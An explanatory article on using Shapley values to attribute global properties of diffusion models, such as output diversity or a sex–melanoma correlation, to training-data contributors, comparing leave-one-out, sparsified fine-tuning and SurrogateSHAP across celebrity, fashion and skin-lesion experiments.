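Leave-one-out attribution compares the full model with models that each lack one contributor. Removing M, the only contributor of images of men, lowers the diversity value from 1 to 0, so M's attribution score is 1. W1 and W2 both contribute images of women, so if either is removed, the model can still learn to generate women from the other. Each therefore scores 0, although a model trained without both would generate only men.

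The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this by averaging each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors can join. M raises the value from 0 to 1 whenever it isn't first, which happens in four of the six orders. W1 raises it only in the order M, W1, W2, and W2 only in the order M, W2, W1. The scores are therefore 2/3 for M and 1/6 each for W1 and W2.

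For $n$ contributors, the score of contributor $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[\mathcal F(\theta_{S\cup\{i\}})-\mathcal F(\theta_S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the other contributors, $\theta_S$ is the model trained on the data of subset $S$, and $\mathcal F$ is the global property. The fraction and the binomial coefficient give each subset the weight it would have if the contributors joined in random order.

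Only the Shapley value meets all four of the following conditions. The scores add up to the difference in the measured property between the full model and an untrained one. Contributors with identical effects get identical scores. A contributor that never changes the property gets zero. If a property is the sum of two others, each contributor's score for it is the sum of their scores for those two.

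Leave-one-out lacks the first property. If two agencies supplied men and two supplied women, removing any one of them would leave diversity unchanged, so all four would score 0, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them 1/4. The forgetting method of Murata and colleagues can also miss the contribution of groups that duplicate each other, because it approximates models that each lack one group.

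### Too many subsets

With 50 contributors there are $2^{50}$ subsets, or about a quadrillion models to train. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that calculating the exact value for even one contributor is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution.

That paper's shortcut considers only the training data relevant to one prediction, then combines the results for many predictions. This works for accuracy, which is an average over separate predictions, and a similar approach might work for the share of women. But entropy can't be divided up this way, because it is not an average of fixed scores for each image.

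Another approach is to sample some subsets and estimate the scores by regression. Researchers train a model on each sampled subset and measure the model's entropy. They then fit $n$ scores so that the scores of each subset's members add up as closely as possible to that subset's measured value. The scores of all contributors must add up exactly to the value for the full set. Very small and very large subsets are sampled most often. With 50 contributors, a subset of size 1 is about 13 times as likely to be drawn as one of size 25.

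This gives the right answer for the three agencies, where all six subsets of one or two agencies have equal weight. If M's score is $a$ and the other two each score $b$, with $a + 2b = 1$, the squared errors add up to $a^2 + 8b^2$. This sum is smallest when $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/6$, which are the Shapley values.

### Pruning and brief fine-tuning

Regression reduces the number of models from a quadrillion to a few hundred, but training a few hundred diffusion models from scratch is still expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Values for Attributing Global Properties of Diffusion Models*, proposed "sparsified fine-tuning" to make each one cheaper. They revised the paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, and the results below come from that version unless stated otherwise. For a model of celebrity faces, the method works like this:

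1. Train the full model on all the data. It has 274 million weights and trains for 20,000 steps.
2. Remove the weights closest to zero, which leaves 70.9 million, and train the smaller model briefly on all the data to restore its quality.
3. For each sampled subset of contributors, continue training the smaller model for 500 steps on that subset's images only.
4. Generate images from the result and measure their entropy.
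5. Fit the Shapley values to the measurements by regression.

Training a model from scratch and generating its images took about 240 minutes per subset, while the shortcut took 23. For 500 subsets on eight GPUs, that comes to 10.4 days from scratch and less than one day with the shortcut.

The shortcut starts from a model already trained on every contributor's images, and 500 steps of fine-tuning may not be enough to remove the influence of the ones left out. Lin and colleagues prove that with enough fine-tuning, the remaining error in the measured property is no larger than the error from pruning. However, the proof assumes that the training loss is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. They also compared the shortcut with real retraining on 100 subsets. The entropies of the two sets of models correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.9, and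 more fine-tuning generally brought them closer.

Two other ways of making a model forget worked much worse in a test on small photographs. Both damaged the images, so the models no longer resembled retrained ones.

### Fifty celebrities

Lin and colleagues used CelebA-HQ to test the method on demographic diversity. They picked 50 celebrities at random from those with at least 15 portraits, which gave 895 images. They treated each celebrity as a contributor. The model generates faces without a prompt.

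They measured diversity with a version of Luccioni and colleagues' cluster method. They generated 1,024 faces with the full model, converted them to BLIP embeddings and grouped these into 20 clusters. They then generated 1,024 faces with each of the other models and assigned them to the same 20 clusters. The global property was the entropy of each model's cluster shares.

The researchers then used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test how well each method's scores predicted this entropy, instead of the loss on one picture. They drew 100 random subsets of 25 celebrities, trained a new model from scratch on each and measured its entropy. They repeated the test with subsets of a quarter and three quarters of the celebrities.

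| Method | LDS, quarter of celebrities | LDS, half | LDS, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, full retraining | 31.52% | 28.58% | 32.26% |
| Shapley, sparsified fine-tuning | 10.05% | 26.34% | 24.08% |
| Pixel similarity (maximum) | 9.53% | 21.70% | 24.76% |
| Embedding distance (average) | 3.59% | 13.83% | 10.89% |
| TRAK | −6.59% | 3.22% | −3.65% |
| Leave-one-out | 11.90% | −1.22% | −8.47% |
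| D-TRAK | −30.77% | −27.23% | −23.67% |
| CLIP similarity (average) | −8.29% | −32.23% | −22.29% |

With half of the celebrities, sparsified fine-tuning came close to full retraining and beat every method that didn't use Shapley values. Leave-one-out did no better than chance, even though it used real retraining. Each celebrity supplies about 18 of the 895 images, so removing one probably changes the entropy less than the randomness of training does.

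The negative scores for D-TRAK and CLIP similarity mean that both methods tended to rank celebrities highly when their presence made the output less diverse. Reversing the CLIP ranking would have predicted the entropy of the half-sized subsets slightly better than full retraining did. This is probably because both methods favor training images related to what the model draws. If the model mostly draws people from a few large clusters, celebrities from those clusters rank highest, and adding more of them makes the output more uniform. The Shapley scores fit this explanation, because their top contributors came mainly from outside the largest clusters.

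### How much a score of 26% is worth

An LDS of 26.34% is low. If the scores and entropies are roughly normally distributed, then given two random subsets, the method would pick the one that leads to the more diverse model about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Maximum pixel similarity, which compares raw pixels and needs no retraining, would be right about 57% of the time.

The test can't reliably tell the last two methods apart, because with only 100 subsets each LDS has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. The paper's intervals are much narrower (about 3 points for sparsified fine-tuning), but they reflect differences between three random initialisations, not the choice of subsets. With three quarters of the celebrities, pixel similarity was slightly ahead.

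Still, there is little reason to expect pixel similarity to work elsewhere. Its score fell from 21.70% to −8.91% when it used the average similarity of a celebrity's portraits instead of the maximum. When Lin and colleagues attributed the Inception Score of a model trained on small photographs, maximum pixel similarity scored −31.80%, while sparsified fine-tuning scored 61.48%. Shapley values also scored over 50% for the aesthetic quality of generated paintings.

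In the 2024 version of the paper, average gradient similarity, one of the simpler methods, scored 25.93% on the celebrities, almost the same as sparsified fine-tuning. In the ICLR version it scored −18.32%. A change this large suggests that the simpler methods' results depend heavily on implementation.

Even full retraining scores below 30% at this subset size. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the entropies differed too little between subsets. Another reason is that LDS adds up the contributors' scores, whereas their effects on entropy are not additive.

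Fitting the scores on too few subsets could also be part of the problem, but the evidence is unclear. As the number of subsets increased from 100 to 500, the LDS of full retraining rose from 49% to 71% on the small photographs. On the celebrity photographs, it rose from 19% to 35% and then fell to 29%.

Lin and colleagues also tried the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight. It reached only 6.79% with full retraining. In theory, it should predict half-sized subsets at least as well as the Shapley value, so noise in the estimates probably has a considerable effect.

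### Removing and keeping celebrities

A second test used the rankings to choose training data. Removing the 20 highest-ranked celebrities and retraining lowered the entropy by 7.83% with the sparsified fine-tuning ranking and by 6.64% with the pixel similarity ranking. Retraining on only the 30 highest-ranked celebrities raised it by 20.0% and 8.89%, respectively.

An original entropy of 2.2 nats, for example, would be equivalent to about nine equally common clusters. Removing the top 20 celebrities would leave the equivalent of 7.6 clusters with sparsified fine-tuning and 7.8 with pixel similarity, which are nearly the same. Keeping the top 30 would give 14 and 11, respectively. The Shapley scores were therefore much better at identifying the celebrities who reduced diversity, which is useful for anyone choosing training data.

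These results show that particular people's data can change how varied a model's faces are, and that retraining can partly identify those people. They are weaker evidence about demographic groups, because the clusters came from faces generated without prompts. Luccioni and colleagues could interpret their clusters using the identity terms in their prompts, but some of the clusters here may represent hairstyles, ages or photographic styles. Someone would have to label the faces to find out whether the celebrities who raised the entropy also made the output more diverse in gender or skin tone.

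The model was also trained on each portrait about 1,400 times, so it may have memorised many of them. In that case, its output would depend mainly on how many portraits each celebrity contributed. A generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images has to generalise much more, and the same contributors might affect its output differently.

### Where one contributor ends and another begins

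The Shapley value depends on who counts as a single contributor. The earlier generator learned from 720 photographs of men and 180 of women and reproduces those proportions, so its output has an entropy of 0.500 nats. If one agency supplied all the photographs of men and another all those of women, a generator trained on either agency's photographs alone would produce no diversity, so each agency gets 0.250 nats.

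Halving the number of photographs of men would raise the entropy to 0.637, so the generator has too many of them. The men's agency still gets a positive score because the score measures what its whole collection contributes, not whether adding more pictures like them would raise the entropy.

Suppose that the men's agency splits into two companies with 360 photographs each. The training data stay the same, but the two companies together get only 0.121 and the women's agency gets 0.379. If every photograph counted as a separate contributor, the photographs of men would have a negative total, because adding one more photograph of a man usually makes the mix less even.

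Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, warn of the opposite problem, a "shell company attack". They prove that a contributor can increase its expected total by splitting up if the benefit of extra data levels off in a particular way, which is a plausible assumption for accuracy. With diversity, as the example shows, splitting up can halve a contributor's score, so contributors might gain by merging instead.

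Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each image and add up the values for each contributor. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of the four usual properties and keeps a group's score the same however the other data are divided. Contributors could no longer gain credit by splitting up or merging. But the men's agency, which otherwise deserves half the credit, would count as reducing diversity. The right answer depends on whether the goal is to decide how to pay the agencies or which photographs to add.

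### Using prompts instead of retraining

SurrogateSHAP, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2026, avoids training a model for each subset. It relies on captions that name the contributor, such as "a Post-Impressionist painting by" a particular artist. It imitates a model that never learned from that artist by running the finished model without the artist's prompts.

The method has three steps:

1. Sample subsets of contributors. For each one, generate images with the finished model, using only prompts that name members of the subset, and measure the global property.
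2. Train a set of decision trees to predict this measurement from the list of contributors.
3. Calculate the Shapley values of the decision trees, which a known algorithm can do exactly.

The trees can represent interactions, such as two contributors whose data duplicate each other. In artificial problems with ten contributors and strong interactions, the trees had an error of 0.010 with 512 measurements, compared with 0.085 for the usual regression. When the contributors' effects simply added up, the usual regression was more accurate.

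In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Lu and colleagues describe the method as 2.9 to 23.4 times more efficient than existing ones. That range is relative to training a model for each subset. According to the paper's running times, the method was only about 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast as sparsified fine-tuning.

### Clothes and skin lesions

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues measured the diversity of clothing and other fashion products. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 4,468 pictures from 100 brands, excluding pictures with human faces, and treated each brand as a contributor. Diversity was the average structural difference within 300 random pairs of generated images, so the experiment did not measure demographic diversity.

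With half of the brands, SurrogateSHAP reached an LDS of 32.41%, compared with 20.34% for sparsified fine-tuning and −3.88% for leave-one-out. The intervals for SurrogateSHAP and sparsified fine-tuning overlap, but SurrogateSHAP scored much higher with a quarter and with three quarters of the brands.

The imitation was only moderately accurate. Across 100 subsets, its predicted diversity had a rank correlation of 0.495 with the diversity of models fine-tuned on those subsets. For FID, on a model of small photographs, the correlation was 0.984. Removing the highest-ranked brands had erratic effects. Diversity fell by 16% when the top 5% were removed, by 17% when the top 10% were removed, and by less than 1% when the top 20% were removed.

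In a second experiment, closer to demographics, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 9,922 close-up photographs of skin lesions from ten hospitals. One classifier predicted the patient's sex from each generated image, and another predicted melanoma, a skin cancer. The two predictions had a correlation of 0.21, although ideally they would be unrelated. Like diversity, this correlation is a property of the whole set of generated images.

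SurrogateSHAP assigned most of the responsibility to Hospital 7. Many of its photographs contained hair, which is associated with male patients and can resemble the dark colouring of melanoma. When the researchers retrained the model without Hospital 7, the correlation between sex and melanoma fell almost to zero. Checking the training labels would have pointed to a different hospital, whose records had the strongest link between sex and melanoma, but removing that hospital only lowered the correlation to 0.11.

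This is the best demonstration so far that contributor attribution can find the source of a demographic pattern. The final check used actual retraining, so it doesn't depend on SurrogateSHAP's approximation. However, the sex classifier was fairly weak. Given one image from a man and one from a woman, it would rank them correctly about 75% of the time. Removing Hospital 7 may mainly have removed the hair that the classifier relied on.

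### Why the shortcut fails for "a doctor"

SurrogateSHAP worked for the hospitals because each had its own prompt. Photographs of doctors from different agencies might all have the caption "a doctor", in which case the method can't distinguish between the agencies.

The equations show why. The output of a model trained on subset $S$ is a mixture of its outputs for the prompts $\mathcal Y_S$ that belong to the subset:

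$$p_{\theta_S}(x)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y_S}\pi_S(y)\,p_{\theta_S}(x\mid y)$$

Here $\pi_S(y)$ is the weight of prompt $y$, and $p_{\theta_S}(x\mid y)$ is the probability that the retrained model draws image $x$ for that prompt. SurrogateSHAP replaces the retrained model with the finished one, $\theta$:

$$\hat p_S(x)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y_S}\pi_S(y)\,p_{\theta}(x\mid y)$$

Choosing a different subset changes which prompts are in the mixture and their weights, but not what the model generates for any one prompt. So if the only prompt is "a doctor", $\hat p_S$ is the same for every subset that contains at least one agency.

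If all the captions from the three agencies in the opening example were "a doctor", SurrogateSHAP would give every non-empty subset a value of 1, even M alone, because the finished model draws both men and women. A model retrained without W1 and W2 would draw only men, but SurrogateSHAP would not detect this. It would give each agency 1/3, instead of 2/3 for M and 1/6 for each of the others.

In the earlier identity for entropy, the method can detect changes in each prompt's weight, and therefore in the variety between prompts. It holds fixed the entropy within each prompt, which measures the variety that someone who types "a doctor" sees.

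Lu and colleagues state the assumption openly. They prove that the error is small if retraining hardly changes the images for each prompt, and they recommend the method for contributors whose prompts don't overlap. But for neutral prompts, a diversity study is meant to measure the same change that the method assumes is small.

Adding the agency's name to each caption would only partly help. The method could then compare the model's images for "a doctor, photographed by agency M" with its images for the same prompt naming W1. But users type "a doctor", and the images for that prompt may not match the average across the prompts that name an agency.

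### What a test on doctors would take

No published experiment like the celebrity one traces gender, race or skin tone in a text-to-image model's output to the contributors of its training data. Such a test would need several contributors whose images have the same neutral captions. Researchers could fine-tune an open model on different subsets of the data, generate images for the neutral prompts, and have people check a sample of the labels. They would also have to keep the sampling settings fixed, because changing those can shift the mix of people on its own.

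The computing time would be manageable. Sparsified fine-tuning of FLUX.1 took Lu and colleagues 54 minutes per subset, including image generation, so 500 subsets would take about 19 days on one GPU. Larger images or more prompts would take longer.

Fine-tuning can only reveal the influence of the images used in fine-tuning. If the original model already draws 80% of doctors as men, the Shapley values divide up the change from that starting point and don't explain the 80%. Tracing the original skew would require training many models on different subsets of the original data, and Lin and colleagues note that training a single diffusion model can take hundreds of GPU days. At 200 days each, 500 models would take 100,000 GPU days. Sparsified fine-tuning might reduce this considerably, but nobody has shown that brief fine-tuning can make a model that large behave as if it had never seen a large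 part of its training data.
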